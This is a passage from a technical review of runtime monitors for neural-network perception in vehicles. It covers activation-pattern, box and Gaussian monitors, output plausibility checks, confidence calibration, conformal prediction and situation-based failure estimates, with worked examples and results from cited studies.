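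The software stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one bit after another and merges branches that continue in the same way. This avoids listing the added patterns one by one, and a lookup takes at most one step per neuron. These diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 bits. For wider layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons with the most influence on the predicted class. They measure influence by how strongly the class's output changes with the neuron's output. In the last layer before the output, this is usually the weight connecting the two.

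The method was tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a network that misclassified 1.19 per cent of the validation images. The last two columns below are calculated from that error rate and the published shares in the second and third columns.

| Distance allowed | Images rejected | Rejections that were errors | Monitor detection rate | Monitor false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
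| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% | 0.4% |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that at distance 2 the monitor rarely issues warnings, and that nearly a third of those warnings are justified. But it also misses 84 per cent of the network's errors.

In the test on German traffic signs, the monitor covered only the stop-sign class and used a quarter of the 84 neurons in the layer. At distance 3, the network had misclassified 54.54 per cent of the images the monitor rejected. All the percentages given for this test fit a sample of 240 images, which would mean six errors among eleven rejections. The paper also describes trying the monitor on a network that picks out the car directly ahead on a motorway, but gives no figures for it.

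Cheng and colleagues argue that the method should be easier to certify than a statistical detector, because any pattern the monitor reports as unseen is guaranteed to be absent from the stored set. An unseen pattern does not necessarily mean the network has made an error, however, and even at distance 2, about two thirds of the warnings on MNIST were for digits the network had classified correctly.

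A single bit also discards the size of a neuron's output. Engineers can use several bits per neuron, but the Hamming distance then loses its physical meaning, according to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023). If 00, 01, 10 and 11 stand for four rising levels, 01 and 10 are neighbours but differ in two bits, while 01 and 11 are two levels apart but differ in one.

### Boxes around normal values

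Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, work with the numbers themselves. For each class, their software collects the activation vectors of the correctly classified training images and sorts them into clusters of similar vectors. It adds clusters until a further one brings little improvement. For each cluster it stores the minimum lᵢ and the maximum uᵢ of every neuron i, which together describe a box. In operation, the monitor accepts a vector v if at least one box of the predicted class satisfies

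lᵢ ≤ vᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every neuron i.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and six training images of pedestrians produce the vectors (1.0, 4.0), (1.5, 5.0), (2.0, 4.5), (4.0, 1.0), (4.5, 2.0) and (5.0, 1.5). The first three might be people seen from the front and the others people seen from the side. With one cluster, the box runs from 1 to 5 for both neurons. With two clusters, one box runs from 1 to 2 for the first neuron and from 4 to 5 for the second, and the other box has these ranges swapped. The two small boxes together cover an eighth of the area of the large one.

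The table shows the results for five new images that the network labels "pedestrian". In the last column, each small box is 25 per cent wider and taller around the same centre, so the first box runs from 0.875 to 2.125 in one dimension and from 3.875 to 5.125 in the other.

| Vector | Network | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes, 25% larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.6, 4.6) | Right | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
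| (2.1, 4.4) | Right | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| (2.1, 3.9) | Wrong | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| (3.0, 3.0) | Wrong | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| (5.3, 3.0) | Wrong | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

Splitting the box removes the empty space between the two groups, so the monitor catches two more errors but also rejects a correct result. With the margin added, it accepts that result again, along with one of the errors. With six clusters, each box would shrink to a single point and the monitor would accept only exact repeats of the training vectors. A percentage margin adds more to a large box than to a small one. Enlarging the single box by 25 per cent would extend it to 5.5, and the monitor would then accept the last error as well.

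An on/off monitor could not separate any of these images because all the values are positive, so every pattern is 11. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) mentions using each neuron's average as the threshold instead. Both neurons average 3.0 here, so the two training groups have the patterns 01 and 10. The monitor would then reject (3.0, 3.0), whose pattern is 00, but accept the other two errors.

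Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitor on four image collections: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and German traffic signs. They trained each network on some of the classes and then showed it images from all of them. The monitor should reject images from classes the network has not learned, because the network cannot classify them correctly. On MNIST, with five classes known and five unknown, enlarging the boxes by 9 per cent removed every false alarm. The traffic signs were harder because each class had fewer than 1,000 training images, too few for the boxes to stabilise. The team compensated by using a setting that produces fewer clusters and by enlarging the boxes by 10 per cent.

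They also built the boxes from both the training and test images of the known classes. This eliminated the false alarms, while the detection of unknown classes often barely changed. The false alarms had to disappear because a box always contains the vectors used to build it. This setup represents a monitor with enough data that new examples of known classes no longer enlarge its boxes, but developers have no simple way to tell when they have reached that point.

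More elaborate shapes did not help much. Octagons, which also limit how pairs of neurons vary together, fit the data more tightly than boxes, but on MNIST, boxes on four layers gave more detections and fewer false alarms than octagons on one. Balls were too coarse because they have the same radius for every neuron, while neurons vary over different ranges.

### Ranges from the average, with votes

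A single extreme training image can widen the range of values that a box monitor accepts. In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues instead use the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's output, computed separately for each class. The monitor counts the neurons whose values lie between μ − 2σ and μ + 2σ, and rejects the input if there are too few.

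As with the separate limits on image properties, a monitor that required every neuron to be in range would reject too many normal images. Each range excludes about 5 per cent of normal values, so in a layer of 40 neurons, an average of two are out of range for a normal image.

Hashemi and colleagues used the same four collections and network designs as Henzinger and colleagues, and set the vote limit in each experiment to give a similar false-alarm rate. Their monitor detected about as many unknown-class images as the boxes or more, with the clearest advantage on CIFAR-10. They also compared layers on MNIST:

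| Layers monitored | Unknown-class images detected | False-alarm figure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.6% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 5.3% |
| 8 | 73.5% | 6.4% |
| 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 80.0% | 9.8% |

Hashemi and colleagues define the false-alarm figure as the share of alarms that are false, which differs from the monitor false-alarm rate. The later layers are clearly more useful to monitor than the earlier ones, and monitoring all four brings a modest gain. They acknowledge that both their method and the boxes sometimes have low detection rates or high false-alarm rates, which they consider a problem for industrial use.

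The method assumes that each neuron's values form a single hump. In the two-neuron example, each neuron's values form two humps, with an overall mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of about 1.55. Each neuron's range is then about −0.1 to 6.1, so both neurons would vote for all five new images, including the three errors. Hashemi and colleagues suggest using mixtures of several Gaussian curves instead. A later paper, *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024), combines the Gaussian method with boxes.

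All these monitors have settings that the developer must choose, such as the layer, the number of clusters, the margin or the vote limit. Live Lab's *Runtime Monitoring of Neural Network* presents Monitizer, a tool that optimises monitors on a given network for a specific task.

### Fitting the monitor only on correct results

Cheng et al. and Henzinger et al. leave out training images that the network gets wrong. A rejection therefore means that the computation is unlike those that led to correct answers, rather than unlike any in training, which is closer to what a safety engineer needs. In the terms of the previous section, this moves the monitor from detecting OOD inputs towards detecting OMS inputs.

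One misclassified training image can noticeably change what the monitor accepts. Suppose the network wrongly labelled a road sign in the training images "pedestrian", with the vector (3.0, 3.0). If the software keeps this vector and assigns it to the first cluster, that cluster's box grows to span 1 to 3 in the first dimension and 3 to 5 in the second. The monitor then accepts two of the three errors in the table, even without a margin.

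Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that it makes no sense to train a monitor to accept misclassified training data, since the network's internal values for such an image probably do not resemble those for other members of its class. In their experiments with six monitors, two network designs and 27 sets of unusual images, removing misclassified images from the training data produced better monitors. Henzinger and colleagues report a similar effect, with fewer missed detections, but do not consider the choice crucial for recognising unknown classes. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) instead records the patterns of both correct and incorrect classifications, so that a monitor could, in principle, recognise a type of failure that had already occurred in training.

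The benefit is limited because networks make few mistakes on their own training data. The traffic-sign network of Cheng and colleagues classified 99.98 per cent of its training images correctly, which leaves about eight errors if they used the whole standard set of 39,209. Developers could instead build the monitor from labelled images not used in training, where errors are more common. Henzinger and colleagues' method allows this because it does not require the original training set.

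Guérin and colleagues also found that good results on OOD images can give a false impression of safety, and that such tests do not identify the monitor that catches the most errors. The box and Gaussian experiments have this weakness because many of their errors came from classes the network had never learned. A pedestrian detector may instead fail on an ordinary pedestrian half hidden by a van.

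### Boxes on an object detector

An object detector returns several results for one image, so the monitor has to check each one separately. For their 2026 runway study, Dario and colleagues adapted a procedure that He, Wu and Bensalem published in 2024 for YOLO, a family of fast detectors. For every runway the detector reported in a training image, they extracted the vector of values from the last layer before the output. They kept only the vectors of correct detections and built boxes around clusters of them. They counted a detection as correct if its overlap with the true runway was at least 70 per cent of their combined area.

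The rates below are calculated from their figures for the 2,212 undamaged test images. The previous section describes the monitors for position and attitude and for image properties.

| Monitors in use | Errors rejected | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Boxes on internal values | 20% | 8% |
| Position and attitude, plus boxes | 37% | 25% |
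| All three | 48% | 39% |

The box monitor caught about as many errors as the image-property monitor and discarded fewer than half as many correct results. It still missed four out of five errors. The monitors caught largely different errors, so combining them raised the detection rate, but it also increased the number of correct results discarded.

The ranking reversed on damaged images. With the strongest artificial noise, the detector was wrong on 82 per cent of the images. The box monitor rejected 6 per cent of those errors and 46 per cent of the correct results, much worse than rejecting images at random. Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor tied to the network is sensitive to the same disturbances as the network. Missed runways may also have contributed, because the monitor has no vector to check when the detector misses a runway. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out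 damaged images with an input monitor first, then using the box monitor for the finer decisions.

The study concludes that these monitors are not yet usable in safety-critical systems because the system loses too many correct results. It covers one small detector and synthetic images, and does not include on/off patterns or the Gaussian method, so it shows how boxes compare with input checks but not which internal method best catches a detector's errors.

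### Checks on the output

Engineers can also check whether the detector's results make sense, without access to the network's internal values. They need to know how the objects behave and how the camera captures them.

The size of a pedestrian's box is an example. On a flat road, a person's height in the image depends on how far below the horizon their feet appear. If the camera is at height c above the road, the feet are y pixels below the horizon and the box is h pixels tall, the person's real height is

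H = c · h / y.

If a camera is 1.4 m above the road and a person's feet appear 70 pixels below the horizon, a bounding box 85 pixels tall implies a person 1.7 m tall. A box 300 pixels tall implies a height of 6 m, so the monitor can reject it. The rule needs no training data, but it assumes that the road is flat and the feet are visible. It would wrongly reject a person on a high wall and accept a life-size picture of a person at the roadside.

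Other checks compare successive images. A pedestrian who is detected in four images, missing from the fifth and detected again in the sixth was probably there all along. This kind of check can reveal a missed detection, which a check on individual boxes cannot. But the monitor can only confirm the gap once the pedestrian is detected again, and by then the braking function has already run without that detection. To react sooner, the monitor has to raise an alarm whenever an object disappears away from the edge of the image, which will sometimes be a false alarm because the person has stepped behind a parked car. The check also cannot reveal a pedestrian whom the detector never reports.

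Kang and colleagues introduced rules like these as "model assertions" in 2018. Guérin and colleagues describe the technique as a way to constrain the shape of predicted boxes. Dario and colleagues cite the same work for detecting objects that appear inconsistently over time. They also describe a 2021 monitor by Chen and colleagues that looks for abnormal sizes and locations, labels that switch class, and objects that disappear. Dario and colleagues consider such methods highly application-specific and dependent on domain expertise. For example, a rule about pedestrians' heights can't be used for runways, so engineers would have to write new rules for the shape a runway should have from each position on the approach.

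### When the supplier hides the model

Heyn and colleagues linked intellectual property protection to a lack of access to inner states. Without that access, a carmaker that receives a closed detector from a supplier cannot use monitors like those above. Dario and colleagues' box monitor does not modify or retrain the network, but it has to read one of its layers. Henzinger and colleagues also state that their method does not work on a black box.

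| What the supplier provides | What the carmaker can check |
|---|---|
| Final detections only | Inputs, plausibility of the detections, consistency over time |
| Detections with confidence scores | The same, plus a limit on the score |
| Detections with the values of one late layer | The same, plus patterns, boxes or Gaussian ranges |
| Detections with an accept-or-reject signal from the supplier's own monitor | Inputs and outputs, and how often the supplier's signal is right on labelled images |

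The carmaker could contract for the third of these arrangements without requiring the supplier to disclose the network's weights, design or training data. The supplier would deliver the values of one agreed layer with each detection. The carmaker would then run its own labelled images through the detector, keep the vectors of the correct results and build the boxes itself. The contract would also have to cover updates, because retraining can change what every neuron responds to and make the old boxes useless. It could require the supplier to announce each new version early enough for the carmaker to rebuild and retest the monitor.

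The supplier may object that a competitor could use the layer's values to train a copy of the network. The supplier could reduce that risk by releasing only on/off bits, but the carmaker could then use only pattern monitoring.

If the supplier will not release any internal values, it can build the monitor itself and deliver only the accept-or-reject signal. The carmaker needs evidence that this signal is useful for its own vehicles. The contract could require the supplier to state the monitor detection rate, the monitor false-alarm rate and the component true positive rate on labelled images from the carmaker's ODD, and to let the carmaker repeat the measurement. The errors in that test should be the detector's own mistakes on those images, because a high detection rate on unfamiliar classes of object would be little evidence that the monitor catches the detector's failures to detect pedestrians.

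## What confidence measures say about correctness

A monitor can use a detector's confidence score without any stored patterns or boxes, but no confidence measure can establish that a single result is right. At best, a score of 0.9 for a pedestrian means that 90% of similar detections are right, and developers have to test whether that is true.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence measure is calibrated if, for every value c,

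P(correct | confidence = c) = c.

Nine out of ten detections with a score of 0.9 should then be right. To test this, developers run the network on labelled images that they did not use for training and sort the results into bins by confidence. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct results. The expected calibration error (ECE) combines the gaps into one number. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, estimate it with ten bins. For correct and wrong results, the formula is

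ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) · |accₖ − confₖ|,

where nₖ is the number of results in bin k, N is the total, accₖ is the share of correct results in the bin and confₖ is the average confidence there. The table shows an invented example with four bins and 1,000 results.

| Confidence | Results | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
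| 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.1 · 0.05 + 0.2 · 0.05 + 0.2 · 0.05 + 0.5 · 0.04 = 0.045, so the confidence is off by 4.5 percentage points on average. The formula doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, although overconfidence is more dangerous. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore add a conservative calibration error, the largest amount by which confidence exceeds correctness in any bin. In this example it is 0.05.

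A well-calibrated confidence measure can be useless for rejecting errors. If a detector is right on 800 of 1,000 images and a measure gives every image a confidence of 0.8, the ECE is 0, but no threshold can separate the errors from the correct results. If a second measure gives 0.6 to every correct result and 0.4 to every wrong one, a threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly, although the ECE is 0.4. Ruchkin and colleagues warn that a monitor could "cheat" as the first measure does, so they also report the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct result has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a measure that cannot distinguish them and 1 for a perfect ranking.

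A monitor with a fixed threshold only needs scores that tend to rank correct results above incorrect ones, because developers can measure the error rate above the threshold even if the scores are not accurate probabilities. The scores must also be calibrated if a safety requirement sets a probability limit that the system has to check for each result, such as "brake only if the probability of a false detection is below 1 per cent".

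Even calibrated scores can be wrong in the conditions that matter most. The next table shows 1,000 hypothetical detections, all with a confidence of 0.9.

| Conditions | Detections | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 828 | 92% |
| Night | 100 | 72 | 72% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Calibration is perfect over all the detections, but 28 per cent of those made at night are wrong instead of 10 per cent. The ECE does not show this because the small gap by day and the large gap at night cancel out within the bin. Rain or dark clothing could have the same effect. Developers can find such gaps only by calculating the calibration error separately for each condition, which requires enough labelled images of each.

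### Scores from the network's outputs

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to zₙ into positive values that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

The simplest confidence measure is the highest softmax value. If the logits for pedestrian, cyclist and background are 4, 2 and 1, the softmax values are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the confidence in "pedestrian" is 0.84. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, note that correct classifications tend to have higher values than wrong ones, but that the values can be too high even for wrong classes. One reason is that training can keep pushing the labelled class's value towards 1 long after the network classifies the training images correctly.

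Softmax values also depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of −6, −8 and −9 give the same confidence of 0.84, although such low values indicate little support for any class. An object unlike anything in the training data can therefore receive high confidence.

Temperature scaling corrects the softmax values after training. Developers divide every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying the formula, and choose the T that best fits the labels in a validation set. With T = 2, the values in the example become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The most likely class stays the same, so the network's accuracy does not change.

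A single temperature cannot correct the gap between day and night in the table above, because two images with the same logits get the same corrected score whatever the time of day. In *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021) write that temperature scaling has no calibration guarantee once the data shift away from the validation set, citing experiments from 2019. They also cite other 2019 work, which found that scaled scores were less well calibrated than earlier papers had reported and that it is hard to know by how much.

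The energy score keeps the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards:

E = −log Σ exp(zⱼ).

The energy score is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. It is −4.2 for the logits 4, 2 and 1, and 5.8 for −6, −8 and −9. High energy means that no class has much support, so the monitor rejects results above a limit. The score misleads when the wrong class has a high logit, for example when the network labels a half-hidden pedestrian "background" because of the van in front. Energy is not a probability, so developers who need one have to fit a curve from energy to the share of correct results. That curve can become inaccurate under new conditions, as temperature scaling can.

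### Ensembles, distances and external estimators

An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately for the same task. The average of their outputs is the confidence, and the spread measures how much the outputs differ. If five networks give "pedestrian" the scores 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, the average is 0.58 and the wide spread is a reason to reject the result. Dropout sampling imitates an ensemble with a single network by running it several times on the same image and switching off a different random set of neurons each time. Both methods multiply the computation for each image, which is a heavy load on embedded hardware.

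Agreement is misleading when all the networks have the same weakness. If none of the training images shows a person behind a large mirror, all five networks may give "pedestrian" a score of 0.05. The spread of their scores is then close to zero, and the monitor accepts the missed detection with a confidence of 0.95. The runs in dropout sampling share weights, so they have even more in common than separate networks do.

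SafeML, a method that Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares recent inputs with the training data as groups. It collects a window of inputs and computes a statistical distance between the two distributions of a feature. One such distance, named after Kolmogorov and Smirnov, is

D = max |F_training(x) − F_recent(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of inputs with a value of at most x. If 30 per cent of the training images have a brightness of 0.4 or less, but 75 per cent of the last 100 images do, D is at least 0.45.

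Like other OOD checks, SafeML can raise an alarm when the network is right and accept images that the network gets wrong. D can also be large on an ordinary street, because a window of a hundred successive camera frames from one street varies much less than a hundred random training images. A longer window reduces this effect but takes longer to fill after a sudden change.

Fraunhofer's "uncertainty wrappers" estimate reliability from outside the network. Developers list quality factors that might affect the result, such as rain, darkness or object size. A decision tree then groups labelled test results by these factors, and each group receives a cautious estimate of its error rate. If the network is wrong on 5 of the 500 results in one group, the observed error rate is 1 per cent, but the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is about 2.1 per cent. The wrapper reports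 the higher figure for each new image in that group. A separate part of the wrapper estimates whether the image comes from conditions that the test data covered.

A wrapper needs no internal values from the detector, so a carmaker could build one around a supplier's closed detector. It would also separate day from night in the earlier example if darkness is one of the factors. Its confidence values are misleading when the list omits a factor such as low sun. Every image in a group also gets the same confidence, so the wrapper cannot rank a clearly visible pedestrian above a half-hidden one unless visibility is also a factor.

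### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single label with a score. Developers choose an error level, such as 1 per cent, and the method makes the sets large enough to contain the correct label in at least 99 per cent of cases.

The method needs a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a label fits an image. A simple choice is 1 minus the label's softmax value. Developers set aside 999 labelled images for calibration, compute the score of the correct label for each and sort the scores from smallest to largest. If a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the score of its unknown correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. The probability that it takes one of the first 990 places, and so is no larger than the 990th smallest calibration score, is 990/1,000, or 99 per cent. The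 990th smallest calibration score is therefore the cut-off, and the set for a new image contains every label with a score up to it. For n calibration scores and an error level ε, the position of the cut-off is (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

Boursinos and Koutsoukos define a label's p-value as the share of calibration scores that are at least as large as the label's score, and they keep the label if its p-value is above the error level ε. With 999 calibration scores and an error level of 1 per cent, they keep a label if at least ten calibration scores are as large as its score. The tenth largest of 999 scores is the 990th smallest, so the two rules keep the same labels.

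If the cut-off is 0.93, a label needs a softmax value of at least 0.07 to enter the set. An image with 0.97 for "stop" gets only that label, and the monitor accepts it. An image with 0.55 for "60 km/h" and 0.38 for "80 km/h" gets both labels, and the monitor rejects it. If no label reaches 0.07, the set is empty. Boursinos and Koutsoukos treat an empty set as a separate signal because it may indicate an input unlike the training data.

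The guarantee holds regardless of how good the network or the nonconformity score is. A poor score only makes the sets larger. But the guarantee is an average over all images, and it requires new images to come from the same source as the calibration images. For example, if 900 of 1,000 new images are taken by day and 100 at night, and the correct label is missing from 2 of the daytime sets and 8 of the night-time sets, the overall error rate is the guaranteed 1 per cent, but the rate at night is 8 per cent. If the car then drives only at night, its overall error rate is 8 per cent. Fog that was absent from the calibration images could raise the rate further, and the method gives no limit on how far.

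### Tests on traffic signs and a robot

Boursinos and Koutsoukos tested the method on 26,640 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes and on 5,456 readings from a wall-following robot with 24 ultrasound sensors. A small network chooses one of four movements for the robot. They used 10 per cent of each dataset for testing and a fifth of the rest for calibration. The networks were right on 96.5 per cent of the traffic-sign test images and 86.8 per cent of the robot's test readings.

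They compared several nonconformity scores. One counts how many of the 15 nearest training examples have a different label from the candidate. Another divides the distance to the centre of the candidate's class by the distance to the nearest other centre. They measured distances between the vectors of values in the layer before the output and, for comparison, between the raw inputs. A third score, the margin, uses only the softmax values. The table gives some results at an error level of 1 per cent, where an error is a set that does not contain the correct label.

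| Data | Nonconformity score | Errors | Sets with several labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 15 neighbours, internal values | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Traffic signs | Softmax margin | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| Traffic signs | 15 neighbours, raw pixels | 0% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | Class centres, raw pixels | 2.5% | 100% |
| Robot | 15 neighbours, internal values | 0.9% | 63.0% |
| Robot | Softmax margin | 0.7% | 58.6% |
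| Robot | Class centres, internal values | 0.9% | 93.9% |

With raw pixels, every traffic-sign output was a set of several labels, so the monitor would have rejected every image. The methods that Boursinos and Koutsoukos propose, which use internal or softmax values, gave several labels for only 2.1 to 8.8 per cent of the signs. On the robot, the same methods gave several labels for 43.6 to 93.9 per cent of the readings. The errors stayed low largely because so many outputs contained several labels.

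The result of 0 per cent errors and 100 per cent ambiguous sets probably arises because the neighbour score cannot exceed 15. If more than 1 per cent of the calibration images have only neighbours from other classes, the cut-off is also 15, and every label qualifies for every image. Each set then contains all 43 traffic signs, so it always includes the right one, but a car cannot act on it.

The conformal guarantee covers all prediction sets, including those that the monitor rejects, so it does not support Boursinos and Koutsoukos's description of a single label as a confident prediction with a well-calibrated error rate. With class centres on the robot, about 33 of roughly 546 test readings did not produce a set with several labels, and about five errors occurred in total. If all five were among those 33, the error rate on the outputs that the monitor did not reject as ambiguous was about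 15 per cent. The published figures do not show where the errors fell. A safety requirement on accepted results therefore needs a separate measurement, even when the guarantee holds.

Developers can avoid ambiguous sets by allowing more errors. One left-turn sign had four possible labels at an error level of 0.1 per cent, two at 0.3 per cent and only the correct one at 1.8 per cent and above. Across all the traffic signs, the neighbour score eliminated ambiguous sets at a level of 2.1 per cent, with an error rate of 2.3 per cent in the test. However, a conformal monitor cannot make a weak classifier both decisive and reliable. The robot needed a level of 14 per cent to eliminate ambiguous sets and had an error rate of 16.5 per cent, higher than the network's own 13.2 per cent.

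In the 2021 study, Boursinos and Koutsoukos trained networks to place examples of the same class close together. With the score based on class centres, this training reduced the share of ambiguous sets at the 1 per cent level from 71.8 to 8.7 per cent for traffic signs and from 67.9 to 45.8 per cent for the robot. The neighbour score left more traffic-sign sets ambiguous after the training, 7.4 per cent compared with 0.1 per cent when it used an ordinary classifier's internal values. In both studies, the calibration and test examples came from the same collections, so the results confirm the guarantee under the conditions it assumes but do not test it in unfamiliar weather or with a different camera.

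### Evidence from successive frames

A single unusual frame is weak evidence that conditions have changed. When the inputs resemble the calibration data, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one normal frame in a hundred has a p-value below 0.01. At 20 frames a second, a camera would produce such a frame every five seconds on average. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) therefore combines the p-values of several inputs into a quantity called a martingale.

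Each p-value p contributes a factor s · p^(s−1), where s is a number between 0 and 1. With s = 0.5, a p-value of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.71 and a p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 5. The product over ten frames then behaves as follows:

| Ten p-values | Product |
|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.03 |
| One of 0.01, nine of 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Three of 0.01, seven of 0.5 | 11 |
| All 0.01 | About 9.8 million |

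One strange frame has little effect on the product, but a run of them makes it grow very quickly. Cai and Koutsoukos average the product over all values of s to avoid choosing one, and raise an alarm based on the logarithm of that average.

The first of the two strangeness measures tested uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error counts as strange. The method reconstructs each image several times with random variations and combines the resulting p-values. The second measure uses a network that maps normal images close to a central point, and scores each image by its distance from that point. This method combines the p-values of the last 5, 10 or 20 frames.

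The test system was an emergency brake in a driving simulator. A network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and was trained on images with rain set between 0 and 20 out of 100. In 92 of 200 simulated runs, the rain rose above 20. Both methods detected all of these runs in all twelve reported settings, and there were at most two false alarms in the other 108 runs. The alarm came on average 12 to 21 frames (0.6 to about 1 second) after the rain passed 20. In one run the paper shows in detail, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car hit the one ahead.

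These are strong results for detecting heavy rain, but 92 runs without a miss are still compatible with a true miss rate of about 3 per cent. The researchers also chose the alarm settings by searching for an average delay below 25 frames, so the figures reflect well-chosen settings. The tests measured whether the alarm recognised unfamiliar input, not whether it recognised errors. In a second experiment, black lines on the road misled a network that steered the car. The methods raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69.

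The theory behind the martingale also requires independent inputs, but successive camera frames depend on each other. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the product would keep growing even on normal frames if they did not limit it to a short window. The autoencoder avoids this problem by drawing several samples from one frame, but ten reconstructions of one image contain less information about the road than ten separate images. In practice, developers have to measure the false-alarm rate on real sequences of frames.

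Boursinos and Koutsoukos report that conformal sets also work less well on sequences, because one frame may contain only part of the information. In earlier work, they kept requesting sensor data until the set contained a single label. A distant speed limit sign that could be 60 or 80 km/h can become clear a few frames later, if the car has time to wait.

### Failure probabilities by situation

A single figure for a detector's reliability can hide poor performance at night or in fog, just as average calibration can. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and estimate the probability of failure in each. Their method treats every object as a trial that the detector passes or fails. If it finds r objects in a situation and misses s, the estimated probability of finding the next one is

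(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The added 1 and 2 represent a neutral starting assumption of 50 per cent, which has less influence as results accumulate. The method also gives an uncertainty of 2 / (r + s + 2), which is 1 when there are no data and approaches 0 as r + s grows.

Herd and colleagues trained a YOLOv12 detector on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, and applied the method to its validation images. For people, the results included the following:

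| Situation | People in the images | People found | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The overall recall of 0.653 looks very precise, but it does not show the detector's weakness in fog. Recall in fog is uncertain because it was measured on only 22 people. The true value could plausibly lie between about 0.10 and 0.44, and several of those people may appear in the same image, which would make the evidence weaker. Even so, the whole range is well below the overall recall. A monitor could use such a table to give less weight to the detector in fog, or the manufacturer could exclude fog from the operational design domain until there are more data.

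CUBICS also combines the situations into a single estimate, weighted by how often each occurs. This gives the same 0.653 for the validation images, but an expected recall of 0.62 for a fleet that operates half the time in clear daylight and half in rain at night. When the situation is uncertain, the method divides each result among the possible situations. If the system gives rain a probability of 80 per cent, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

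This division depends on recognising the situation correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned clear-day results to fog at dawn, even a small share visibly raised the estimate for fog, because there were few real results to outweigh them. The number of situations also limits the method, since ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations and even 24,650 people would leave an average of only 24 in each. The method also assumes that the failure rate within a situation stays constant, and it counts a missed pedestrian in the distance the same as one directly ahead.

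The study measured recall, not the calibration of the detector's scores. Checking calibration in each situation takes more data than checking recall, because developers must also divide the data for each situation into confidence bins. With ten bins, the 22 people in fog would come to about two per bin. A low overall calibration error is therefore weak evidence about calibration in rare conditions, and developers usually have too few labelled images of those conditions to check it directly.

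### Combining confidences for the whole system

A system may depend on several conditions at once, each with its own confidence. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use the example of an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Engineers verified before the mission that the vehicle is safe under certain assumptions, including the following:

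- A1: the vehicle's state is one that the verification covered.
- A2: the vehicle moves as the model predicts.
- A3: the error in the distance to an obstacle stays within a limit.
- A4: the errors in the distance and direction to the pipeline stay within limits.
- A5: the detector misses no obstacle.
- A6: the detector reports no obstacle that does not exist.

Not every assumption matters all the time. If the detector has reported an obstacle (D), a missed obstacle is not the current problem, so A5 is irrelevant. If it has reported nothing, A3 and A6 are irrelevant. According to this reasoning, the verified guarantee applies when

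(¬D ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A4 ∧ A5) ∨ (D ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A4 ∧ A6).

The paper's formula swaps A5 and A6 relative to its explanation, probably by mistake. Including only the relevant assumptions keeps the combined confidence from being lower than necessary.

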